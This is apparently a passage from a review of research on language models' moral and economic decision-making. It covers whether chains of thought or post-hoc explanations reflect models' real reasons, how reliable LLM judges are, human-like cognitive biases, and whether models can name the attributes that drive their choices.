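In all four kinds of dilemma, models gave more consequentialist reasons when they explained their decision after making it. If every reason belongs to one theory or the other, the overall scores imply that about 53% of reasons were consequentialist when models reasoned first and about 62% when they decided first. Chains of thought were still slightly consequentialist on average, so Samway and colleagues' claim that they tend to favour deontological principles is true only in comparison with post-hoc explanations.

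Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first relies on associations from its training, such as those between social groups and worth, and then constructs a consequentialist justification. Across models, the kinds of reasons a model gave correlated more closely with how often it saved the larger group when it reasoned first than when it decided first. The researchers conclude that chains of thought are probably more faithful than post-hoc explanations, though they say they cannot establish causality.

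The main problem with this conclusion is that the order changed the decisions as well as the reasons. Suppose a model must choose between saving one doctor and saving five criminals. If it reasons first, it may save the five and write that all lives are equal. If it decides first, it may save the doctor and write that doctors contribute more to society. The judge would code the appeal to equality as deontological and the appeal to contribution as consequentialist. Deciding first would then lead the model to save the larger group less often but give more consequentialist reasons, as in the actual results, even if both rationales were completely faithful. A fairer comparison would use only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in both orders.

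The correlations don't solve this problem, because each one compares whole models. For example, model X might save the larger group in 90% of dilemmas and mention the number of lives in 90% of its rationales, while both figures are 60% for model Y. The two rates would then be perfectly correlated across the models. But X might mention the number of lives every time it saves the smaller group and leave it out only when it saves the larger one. The correlation would be just as strong, even though X's rationales would be a poor guide to its individual decisions.

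General ability could also produce correlations between models' reasons and their choices, even if the reasons did not cause the choices. Models that scored higher on the general-knowledge test saved the larger group more often and, when group sizes differed, gave more consequentialist reasons.

The correlations may also be weaker for post-hoc explanations because more models chose by position when they had to decide immediately, which would make their choices less closely related to any moral reason. A model that always picked the first option would score 0.5 for saving the larger group if each group came first equally often, and the average of 0.641 is not far above that. If the models gave moral reasons for choices they made by position, their explanations would still be unfaithful, but the correlations alone can't show that this happened.

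The two prompts also differed in wording. Most models wrote the scratchpad first even when asked for a decision followed by a "Scratchpad", so the researchers changed the label to "Reasoning" in the decision-first version. They suspect that the word "scratchpad" prompts models to think step by step. Some of the difference between the two versions may therefore come from the label rather than the order.

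Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary models, which wrote their reasons before deciding. Five of the six reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, and all six saved the larger group more often. Two of the pairs are especially useful because each compared the same Qwen 3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. Switching it on raised the consequentialist score by 0.17 in one pair and 0.22 in the other. Extra reasoning therefore does not always make the reasons more deontological, although for ordinary models, writing reasons before the decision went with a lower score.

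The experiment is stronger evidence that asking for reasons first can change what a model decides, much as it changed how people solved the Tower of Hanoi. A researcher who asks for reasons first may get a faithful account of a decision the model would not otherwise have made. Asking afterwards avoids this problem but yields only a post-hoc explanation. To test whether a chain of thought influences the answer, researchers have to alter the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes.

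### How reliable are LLM judges?

An LLM judge can code hundreds of thousands of rationales, but researchers still need to check its work against human coding. Samway and colleagues found that their judge had a precision of 0.845 (the share of its labels that a human coder also assigned) and a recall of 0.859 (the share of the human coder's labels that it found). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 meaning a perfect match, was 0.820.

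One graduate student coded 64 responses, and another coded eight of them. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.808, but eight responses are too few for a precise estimate. F1 doesn't correct for chance, so it isn't comparable with kappa.

All the checked responses came from two models that had reasoned before choosing. Nobody tested whether the judge was equally accurate on post-hoc explanations. The scores for the two orders differed by only 0.178, so a difference in the judge's accuracy could affect the comparison. If the judge tended to overlook deontological reasons in post-hoc explanations, for instance, part of the gap would come from coding errors.

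Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models reason differently about matters such as bribery and tax evasion when they use the languages of countries with weaker institutions. Six models answered moral questions in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Three of the models, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, also coded each rationale on a five-point scale from abstract philosophical argument to a diagnosis of how well institutions work.

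No judge coded text from its own model, which prevents a model from favouring its own style of argument. Powdthavee also preregistered the study, publishing his plan before collecting the data. The plan allowed him to test his prediction about styles of reasoning only if the judges reached a kappa of at least 0.70, but they reached 0.492. In his earlier study with two judges, kappa was 0.413 for the same scale. Across nine scales in that study, it ranged from 0.008 for appeals to moral purity to 0.649.

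Powdthavee followed his rule and did not run the planned test as specified. His methods also mention 0.50 as a threshold for moderate reliability, but the judges narrowly missed that too, at 0.492. Without a threshold set in advance, a researcher could easily call that score moderate and go ahead with the test.

He did report some results as exploratory. When judges disagreed, he used the code nearer the philosophical end of the scale, which made his prediction harder to confirm. He had predicted that reasoning styles would vary more between languages in dilemmas about institutions than in personal ones, but they varied slightly less. When he divided the institutional dilemmas further, he found more variation in those that left the state of the institutions unclear than in those that described the institutions' failure openly. This fits his theory that explicit wording triggers a uniform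 response that models learned in training. But the judges agreed so little that these differences may instead come from how they applied the scale in each language.

A kappa of 0.492 could correspond to raw agreement of nearly 80%, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. After Powdthavee combined the judges' codes, 74% of the rationales about institutions fell into the philosophical category. If each judge had used that category about as often, two judges would have agreed by chance more than half the time. Most of the raw agreement would come from this common category, and the judges would be much less reliable on the rarer styles that Powdthavee most wanted to find.

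The two studies also gave their judges different tasks. A reason such as "save the most lives" usually appears openly in the text, while Powdthavee's judges had to assess the style of a whole argument, so a method that works well with one codebook may not work well with the other. Powdthavee's judges were also compared only with each other. Language models learn from similar text and may share mistakes, so even a high kappa between them would not show that people would code the rationales the same way.

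### What readers notice and what they can't

Close reading can catch things that a set of categories misses. Samway and colleagues print 13 responses with the judge's codes to illustrate their categories, and several of the responses contain something unexpected.

In a choice between saving an elderly woman and an elderly man, a model mentioned future contributions and dependents but treated neither as decisive. It then saved the woman, giving as its reason that society has historically tended to put women first. The judge coded the contributions and the dependents but not this last reason, which fits none of the 16 categories. A human reader could notice the omission and add a category for social custom.

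Another model had to choose between two criminals and two women. It found no moral reason to prefer either pair and wrote, "I will select the first group as presented." The judge coded this as treating people equally and choosing at random. But always choosing the first group isn't random. It lets position influence the choice, as it did when Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers picked stockings, though the shoppers denied that influence and the model openly stated it as a rule.

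Readers can also find contradictions between a rationale, its coding and the decision. Asked to choose between saving five men and five homeless people, a model wrote that it might be slightly better to save the group with the higher social standing, then chose the homeless people. The judge coded the rationale as favouring the underprivileged, which is the opposite of what the text recommends. It could not have detected the conflict with the decision because its input did not include the decision. The example also shows that a rationale written before a choice can support the other option.

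In another response, a model chose two men over two boys, partly because the men supposedly had "a longer life expectancy". The judge coded only the model's appeal to the men's past contributions to society, so the codes omit both the life expectancy argument and its obvious error. In Neuman and colleagues' study, Gemini agreed to push the man off the footbridge, but its explanation, that a language model cannot replicate the emotional and moral weight of such a decision, was not a reason to push him.

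A reader can find an omission only by comparing the rationale with the problem. Neuman and colleagues had models decide whom to leave behind on a sinking ship with nine people, including the model itself, and a lifeboat for eight. Few of the models seemed to notice that they could give up their own place, although Claude and Gemini raised the idea of self-sacrifice. Such omissions would probably be easier to find in more realistic problems. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all studies gave the model a scenario with the morally relevant facts already picked out, and only one required the model to find them in a raw stream of information.

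A factor missing from a model's rationale may still have influenced its choice, and a contradiction between the rationale and the choice does not show what produced the choice. Researchers can investigate both with further tests. For example, if a model writes that it favours people of higher standing and then saves the homeless group, an experimenter can swap the order of the groups and change their descriptions to see which change alters the decision.

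High agreement between coders cannot replace an experiment that tests whether a model's stated reason drove its choice. Suppose a model saves five doctors over five homeless people and writes that doctors will contribute more to society. Ten coders could all correctly code this reason as "future contributions" even if the model picked the doctors because they came first in the prompt. If researchers reversed the order and the model then saved the homeless people, writing that they were more vulnerable, the coders could all agree on that reason too.

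## Decision problems from psychology and economics

Many problems in psychology and economics have a right answer, unlike most moral dilemmas, and researchers have recorded for decades how people get them wrong. One way to test whether models decide as people do is to give them the same problems and see whether they make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared right answers that a model reasons like people. Any sound method leads to the right answer, so a person and a model may reach it in quite different ways. There are many ways to be wrong, so if a model keeps making the same mistake as people, the two probably have something in common. However, the model may have copied the mistake rather than arrived at it by thinking as people do, since language models learn from text in which people make these mistakes and psychologists describe them.

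### Right answers and wrong reasons

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined antinuclear protests. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? People tend to choose the feminist bank teller, as *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) recounts.

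That answer can't be right, because

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given that she is a teller)

and the last term is at most 1. Suppose that 1,000 women fit the description and 20 of them are bank tellers. Even if 19 of those 20 are feminists, there are still more bank tellers than feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call the mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The usual explanation is that people judge how well Linda fits each description instead of how probable it is.

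A model's answer and its reasoning can each be right or wrong, as these invented rationales show:

| Answer | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank teller (right) | "Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller." | "Outspoken people enjoy working with customers." |
| Feminist bank teller (wrong) | "Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so I choose the feminist bank teller." | "She cared about discrimination, so she is probably a feminist." |

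Only the rationale at the bottom right resembles the typical human mistake. A researcher who marks only the answers would also count the rationale beside it as human-like and give full credit to the remark about customers.

Real models have produced such mismatches. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a variant of the problem in which a woman is reading in a café. Other researchers wrote this variant so that models could not have seen it in training. People who answered correctly understood that two things together are less probable than either one alone. GPT-3.5 did not use this rule but apparently reasoned that the woman had not confirmed an interest in reading, which could lead to the right answer only by luck.

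Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models 12 classic tasks, ten times each, and found clearer cases of reasoning that didn't match the answer. On a problem about sharing out marbles at random, Google's Bard gave the right answer all ten times, but always with faulty reasoning. Another task, a version of the Wason task, asked which letters must be turned over to check whether a rule holds. On one run of this task, Bard correctly explained that letters 3 and 4 both needed turning over, but its final answer was letter 4 alone.

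### Batteries of bias tests

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi scored every response on whether it was correct and whether it was human-like. They counted a response as human-like if it was correct and soundly reasoned, or if it showed the bias that psychologists had documented for that task. The models date from 2023 and are now very old. This is how the responses of five of them divide:

| Model | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Human bias | Other mistake | No answer |
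| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

All seven models made other mistakes more often than they showed the human bias. GPT-4 had the highest human-like score, 73.3%, but nearly all of that came from correct, well-reasoned answers to problems that people often get wrong, so the score partly measures ability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also treat the models' inconsistency across ten runs as a difference from people. That is harder to judge, because a person asked the same question ten times would remember it.

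Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, gave ChatGPT 18 tests of biases that matter to managers. It was often more accurate than people on openly mathematical problems, but it was highly overconfident, and its preferences could change with the wording of a choice. According to the INFORMS press release *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), ChatGPT showed human-like biases in nearly half the tests. It did not neglect base rates (how common something is to begin with) or continue a failing project because of money already spent. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on analytical problems but sometimes more biased on matters of judgment.

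The title of the press release is overstated. Chen and colleagues chose biases that are common in people, so a model that made decisions the way people do should have shown most of them.

It turns out to matter which half. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, and asked each question 100 times. One of the preference questions has two parts:

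- You have been given $1,000. Do you take another $500 for certain, or an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing?
- You have been given $2,000. Do you accept a certain loss of $500, or an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing?

Most people take the certain $500 in the first part and gamble in the second. But both certain options leave them with $1,500, and both gambles leave them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cared only about how much money they ended up with would answer both parts the same way. The belief questions test whether people draw the right conclusion from evidence, for instance whether they account for sample size.

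The more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people and questions about beliefs more rationally. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions mostly correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Size alone is a weaker predictor than these examples suggest. Within the same generation, larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers about preferences than smaller ones, but the increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

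Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and answered every belief question correctly. Judged by its mistakes, it chooses between gambles much as people do but follows statistical rules when it weighs evidence. Bini and colleagues suggest that the human-like preferences come partly from training on people's ratings of answers, and the accurate beliefs from more data and computing power, but they did not test either explanation.

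The researchers did find a difference between the models and people that they would have missed by asking a single question. When people see a series of numbers and forecast the next ones, they usually overestimate how much each value depends on the one before it. The larger models were nearly free of this bias when they predicted one step ahead. They began to overestimate as people do when the researchers told them what kind of formula generated the numbers, although this information has no effect on people's forecasts.

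### Matching people on one measure

*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) uses a problem about ordering stock before demand is known. If the profit on each item is high, it pays to order more than the average demand, because a lost sale costs more than an unsold item. If the profit is low, it pays to order less. People order too little in the first case and too much in the second. In one version of the problem, the average orders were:

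| | High profit | Low profit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best order | 225 | 75 | −150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | −43 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −7 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −7 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 | +11 |

*Large Language Newsvendor* counts this as evidence that models repeat the human bias and sometimes exaggerate it. When profits were high, GPT-4o's orders were within one item of the human average. But when profits fell, people cut their orders by 43 items, while GPT-4o cut its orders by only 7. A player who always ordered 170 items would show the "human" bias in both cases while ignoring profit, which ought to matter most.

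Sun and colleagues' shopping experiment applies the same idea to decision weights. In the theory they tested, a shopper choosing between a fancy jar of jam and a standard one calculates

advantage of fancy jam = quality weight × quality difference − price weight × price difference

and buys the fancy jam if the result is above zero. Say that the fancy jam is 4 points better and costs $5 more. If both weights are 1, the advantage is −1 and the shopper buys the standard jam. Now the shopper hears that this is a treat. According to the theory, the quality weight might rise to 1.5 and the price weight fall to 0.8, which makes the advantage 6 − 4 = 2. But the weights could also become 2 and 1.2. The advantage is then 8 − 6 = 2, and the shopper buys the same jam even though price now matters more than before.

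If the shop raises the price of the fancy jam by another dollar, the advantage falls by 0.8 for one shopper and by 1.2 for the other. Sun and colleagues therefore raised the premium product's price in steps until it had doubled, and separately varied how good its description made it sound. They left GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two leading commercial models in the study, out of this part of the experiment because those models do not provide the probabilities needed for the calculation.

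The ten remaining models all chose coherently, buying the premium product less often as its price rose and more often as its quality rose. But the cues did not consistently shift the weights they gave price and quality in the way the theory predicts for people. Six of the ten models shifted both weights in the predicted direction when the cue was the kind of shop (a curated specialty page or a marketplace sorted by price). None did when the cue was the reason for shopping (an upgrade or a routine replacement).

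The results supported other parts of the theory better. Cues had the most effect on products that were neither obvious treats nor obvious necessities. On a new problem with no cue, models chose the premium product 74% of the time after seeing eight shopping problems with treat-like cues, compared with 49% after seeing eight with practical cues. So the models may well sort purchases into kinds, as the theory says people do, but then use those categories differently than people do.

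Extra reasoning left the effect of the context cues about the same in two Qwen 3 models and increased it in two others. A common explanation of context effects in people is limited attention, which would predict a smaller effect when a model reasons for longer.

### Estimating how a player learns

Price and quality are visible, so an experimenter can vary them directly. To study memory and caution, which are hidden, psychologists fit a behavioural model in which each number, or *parameter*, represents some feature of how a player learns or chooses.

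Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, did this for the Iowa Gambling Task. The player draws 80 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties are heavy enough to make them worse in the long run. C and D are equally good on average, but D has fewer and larger penalties. Players know none of this at the start.

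The behavioural model, in its usual form, has three steps:

1. It converts each result into a subjective value. A gain of x counts as x^α and a loss of x counts as −λ × x^α, where α is *outcome sensitivity* and λ is *loss aversion*. If α is 0.5 and λ is 2, winning 100 counts as 10 and losing 100 counts as −20.
2. It keeps a running value for each deck. After every round it multiplies the old values by a number between 0 and 1, then adds the new result to the deck that the player chose. Li and colleagues call this number the *learning rate*, though it works like memory: the closer it is to 1, the longer old results count.
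3. It gives decks with higher running values a higher probability of being chosen. *Choice consistency* sets how strongly the best deck is favoured.

All five models scored higher than the 120 human participants. The score is the share of cards from good decks minus the share from bad ones, so a player who always draws from C gets the same score as one who always draws from D. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from C and D, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred D, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred C. Every model also had a higher fitted learning rate, outcome sensitivity and choice consistency than people, and all except GPT-4o had higher fitted loss aversion.

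The set-up may explain part of the difference in learning rate. In each round, the prompt listed all of the model's earlier choices and their results. People saw their results and running total, but apparently had to remember which deck had produced each result. With a written record, they might also have had a higher learning rate.

People and models can get similar scores but lose points for different reasons. In Guiomar and colleagues' game with four buttons, a perfect player would have a 67.8% chance of finding the button that favours red. People fell 7.3 percentage points short of this, 1.5 because of the buttons they pressed and 5.8 because of the conclusions they drew. Models using extended reasoning fell 8.0 points short, 5.1 because of their presses and 2.9 because of their conclusions.

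Guiomar and colleagues also fitted parameters to this game. One of them, β, describes memory. When β is positive, evidence fades with time, and its weight after a number of rounds is

weight = e^(−β × rounds since)

With β at 0.5, evidence from three rounds ago has a weight of about 0.22. With β at 0, all the evidence counts equally, and with β below 0, earlier evidence counts more. Another parameter measures how reliably the player's final guess follows the evidence. The researchers checked their method by simulating players with known parameters and recovering them. The fitted model also predicted new choices better than a simpler one that used only how often each player picked each button.

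Extended reasoning usually moved the models' parameters closer to people's, with β nearer to 0 and final guesses that followed the evidence more reliably. But a β near 0 means only that a player gives old and new evidence equal weight. A person might do that by keeping a running impression of each button, while a model might reread the list of results before every guess and count the reds in writing. The fitted parameter would be the same because it describes how choices depend on the evidence, not the steps in between.

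To observe those steps more directly, Guiomar and colleagues recorded the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available reasoning model, during 50 games at high reasoning effort and 50 at low effort. They could predict the model's choice of button from this activity quite accurately. They then followed one game in which the evidence first favoured button C and, from about round 11, button A. At high effort, the activity moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A, and settled there by round 14. At low effort, it stayed close to the pattern for C. The fitted parameters had predicted both results.

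The evidence comes from one game, and the researchers say it is only correlational. They also measured activity in the last few pieces of reasoning text in each round, where the model may already have chosen a button or even named it. The activity may therefore reflect the outcome of the decision more than the process behind it.

Whether parameters match can depend on the formula used. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between pairs of gambles. They fitted one parameter for risk, which is below 1 for players who avoid it, and another for how players treat probabilities. When the odds were stated, people's values were 0.87 and 0.79, and GPT-5.1's were 0.87 and 0.81. These similar values do not establish that GPT-5.1 takes risks as people do. Among the seven leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the choices closest to people's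 overall, and its correlation with them was only 0.42.

The fitted model had two more parameters, which measured how reliably players chose the better option by their own standards. GPT-5.1 was very reliable for both gains and losses. People were moderately reliable for gains and close to random for losses, so they differed from GPT-5.1 mostly in reliability.

Ge and colleagues then tried another common formula, which fitted about equally well but gave people a risk parameter of 0.04 instead of 0.87. If the value of a sum of money is the sum raised to the power of this parameter, then winning $100 is worth 83% more than winning $50 when the parameter is 0.87, but only 3% more when it is 0.04. Depending on the formula, the same people's choices therefore look either very similar to a model's or completely different. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted values as precise.

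### Questions the model has seen before

A model may answer a famous problem from memory. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, Bard was the only model that recognised the Linda problem by name. It did so in all ten runs and was also the only model that answered correctly every time.

In the even better-known Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, though many people think switching makes no difference. GPT-3.5 solved this problem ten times out of ten but never solved the classic Wason task. Claude 2 also solved the Monty Hall problem every time without ever naming it, so a model may have seen a problem before even when its answer doesn't name it.

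Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also used versions of three tasks that people find easier because the wording gives more context. For the models, only the task about interpreting an AIDS test became easier, and the Llama 2 models did no better even on that. The models' familiarity with the original wording could explain why the easier versions rarely helped.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer models. It compares well-known probability puzzles with disguised versions that have the same structure. Models did better on the familiar wording, and those that did not write a chain of thought did worst. The set also includes a changed Monty Hall problem in which the contestant should not switch, so the memorised answer is wrong. However, stronger models occasionally named the original puzzle despite the disguise.

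Models can also make human-like mistakes by drawing on remembered articles about the Linda problem, which report the popular answer along with the correct one. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human biases and told them to avoid those mistakes. On the three questions most closely related to the summary, human-like answers rose by about 20% and rational ones fell by about 29%. Bini and colleagues attribute this to too much information, but the summary may simply have given the models the human answers.

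Memory might explain part of the split between preferences and beliefs. Textbooks mark one answer to a belief question as correct, but for a preference question they mostly report what people chose. Bini and colleagues used the original wording, so a model that remembers these texts better could look more rational on belief questions and more human on preference questions. Their other experiments count against memory as the full explanation. Those experiments used newly generated numbers and charts of real share prices, which models are unlikely to have memorised with answers attached. Larger models still made more rational short-term forecasts and mostly more human-like investments.

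### Labels and positions

A model's answer may also depend on how the options are labelled. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that calling the options in driving dilemmas "Case 1" instead of "(A)" could change which one a model chose. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the same option slot up to 91.67% of the time. Averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem, but telling the model that the options were in random order did not.

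Researchers disagree about whether the label or the position matters more. *GYROval* describes a 2024 study in which labels had the larger effect. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models favoured options near the top of long lists even when the researchers numbered the lists in reverse, so position was responsible in that case.

Sun and colleagues showed every pair of products in both orders. This balances out a preference for the first option or for the letter A, but it can't distinguish between them, because the first option was always labeled A. To separate them, an experimenter would also have to label the first option B in half the trials.

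In games with many rounds, an early preference also affects what the model learns. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) describes this problem in a card-deck game like the Iowa task. A model that starts with the deck the prompt favours sees more of that deck's results. Shuffling the decks reduced the effect of prompt order but did not remove it. Li and colleagues also rotated the order of the options, which should limit the problem but may not remove it.

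### Asking for an explanation can change the choice

Ge and colleagues asked for each choice with no explanation, with a one-sentence explanation, and with a short mathematical explanation. They compared the answers with those of an ideal player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Such a player would prefer a 70% chance of $100, worth $70 on average, to a certain $60.

Most models chose more like this ideal player when they had to add one sentence of explanation. Their choices were often further from the ideal player's when they had to give a mathematical explanation than when they had to give the single sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the ideal with either kind of explanation. Ordinary chat models changed the most. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained for mathematical reasoning hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, behaved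 much like the chat models. Two other reasoning models changed only when asked for a mathematical explanation.

It is not clear how the request changed the choice. Some models may have written their reasons first and then followed them. But the request is in the prompt from the start, so it could influence even a model that states its choice before explaining it. Ge and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. They also did not give people all three kinds of request, so the experiment can't show whether models are more easily swayed than people, whose choices can also change when they have to give reasons.

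The same uncertainty affects the bias tests. Bini and colleagues asked models to give a brief explanation with every choice, along with a confidence score and a statement of whether the reasoning was intuitive or analytical. They measured biases only when models had to explain their choices, and the same models might have chosen differently if the prompt had asked only for an answer.

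## The attribute a model names and the attribute that predicts its choice

Freedman and Toni also asked models to give a reason for every choice, but limited the reason to the name of one attribute. Coders therefore don't have to interpret the reason, and it is specific enough to check.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether they accepted a general principle, such as sacrificing one life to save five, and then had them choose in particular scenarios. Small changes to a scenario often reversed the choice. But someone can accept a general principle and still have good reason to make an exception. In Freedman and Toni's study, the models reported on the choice they had just made, so such exceptions can't explain a mismatch.

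### How the test works

Besides drugs, Freedman and Toni used choices between policies and between software products. Each theme had a goal and four attributes rated low, medium or high:

| Theme | Goal over five years | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | Benefit patients | Efficacy, adherence, safety, durability |
| Policy | Benefit a community | Effectiveness, compliance, safety, ease of implementation |
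| Software | Help a small team run its systems | Capability, ease of adoption, reliability, maintainability |

Each theme had 400 pairs of options for fitting the behavioural model and another 100 for testing it. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The researchers showed each pair with the attributes in two orders and swapped the labels A and B within each order, giving four versions. Models answered each version three times, which produced 1,200 test answers per theme for each model setting.

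The eight settings were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. All four models are small, so the results may not apply to leading models.

The researchers fitted a separate behavioural model, using the logistic formula given earlier, for each theme and setting. An attribute's contribution to choosing A is its decision weight multiplied by A's lead on that attribute. An invented pair of drugs might look like this:

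| Attribute | Weight | A's lead | Contribution to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Adherence | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Durability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, so the behavioural model gives A a probability of about 0.75 and predicts that choice. Efficacy is the revealed driver because it contributes most in A's favour. A language model that answers "A. Safety." makes the predicted choice but names a different attribute from the revealed driver.

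The answer "B. Adherence." matches neither. Adherence is a sensible reason for choosing B because it is the only attribute on which B is better. But in their main results, Freedman and Toni define the driver by the predicted choice, which is A. A faithful reason can therefore count as a mismatch when the behavioural model predicts the wrong option.

In a separate conversation, the researchers also asked the same language model to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, without choosing a drug. They added the scores of the attributes favouring A and subtracted those favouring B. They counted a positive total as a choice of A and the highest-scoring attribute as the reason. For example, if efficacy (0.6) and safety (0.7) favoured A and adherence (0.5) favoured B, the total would be 0.8, so they would record a choice of A with safety as the reason.

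### Choices are easier to predict than reasons

The behavioural model matched the language models' choices much more often than the attributes they named:

| Agreement with the behavioural model | Direct answer: choice | Direct answer: attribute | Scoring method: choice | Scoring method: attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 78.9% | 63.3% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
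| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| All themes | 80.4% | 61.0% | 76.7% | 61.3% |

The estimated weights help predict choices. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted 69.2% of them, and a rule that picked the option better on more attributes predicted 63.4%.

The behavioural model's score may also be close to the best possible. When Freedman and Toni compared pairs of answers to the same problem, across its different versions and repetitions, the choices agreed only 73.3% of the time. If a model picks one option with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.733 gives a p of about 0.84 for the more likely option, so even a rule that always identified that option would match only about 84% of answers.

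Freedman and Toni conclude that models have "limited verbal access" to the attributes that drive their decisions. But the gap between 80.4% and 61.0% overstates the problem, because when the predicted choice is wrong, the attribute usually doesn't match either. If models only named attributes that favoured the option they chose, every attribute match would be among the 80.4% of answers where the choice also matched, and the attribute would match in 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%, of those answers.

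But a model could get much of the way to 76% without knowing anything about its own decision. Suppose it names an attribute at random from those that favour the predicted option. If the researchers drew the ratings evenly and independently, the option with more advantages has one advantage in 24% of pairs, two in 60% and three in 16%. When it has only one, the guess must be right. Even if the behavioural model always predicted the option with more advantages, the guesser would name the driver at a rate of

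0.24 × 1 + 0.60 × 1/2 + 0.16 × 1/3 = 0.59

or 59%. The rate would be higher if the behavioural model sometimes predicted the option with fewer advantages. A better test of self-knowledge would count only the pairs in which the chosen option has at least two advantages.

Freedman and Toni checked for careless answers by replacing durability with an irrelevant attribute of the drug's packaging. Models named the symmetry of the packaging in 0.3% of answers and the thickness of the label's border in 0.2%. These attributes were also rarely the revealed driver (1.6% and 1.1%). So models were not naming attributes at random from the full list, but they could still have been giving whatever reason sounded plausible, since a packaging detail is not a plausible reason to choose a drug.

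In another test, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, both without extended reasoning, chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. The plans had six attributes, including threat reduction, speed of deployment and continuity of service. Here the researchers defined the driver by the option the model actually chose, so a wrong prediction did not automatically make a faithful reason count as a mismatch. The behavioural model predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen's, but the driver matched the attribute named in only 64.4% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 56.0% of Qwen's. Having six attributes gives a model more ways to name the wrong one. Even so, Qwen's choices were more predictable than GPT-5-mini's while its reasons were less accurate, so more predictable choices do not guarantee more accurate reasons.

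### Extended reasoning improves most reports

Averaged over the three main themes, extended reasoning brought the named attributes closer to the revealed drivers for three of the four models:

| Model | Choice, without reasoning | Choice, with reasoning | Attribute, without reasoning | Attribute, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
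| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

For those three models, agreement on the attribute rose in every theme, although their choices became slightly less predictable on average. With the same adjustment for wrong predictions, GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning may have named the revealed driver in as many as 91% of the cases where its choice matched. At that rate, there would be little sign that the model has limited ability to report what drives its choices.

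Ministral's results fell on both measures with reasoning. The same adjustment gives at most 73% without reasoning and 67% with it, so its less predictable choices could account for about two-thirds of the fall in its attribute score. The comparison also uses two versions of Ministral, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason, whereas for the GPT-5 models the researchers only raised the reasoning effort from "minimal" to "low".

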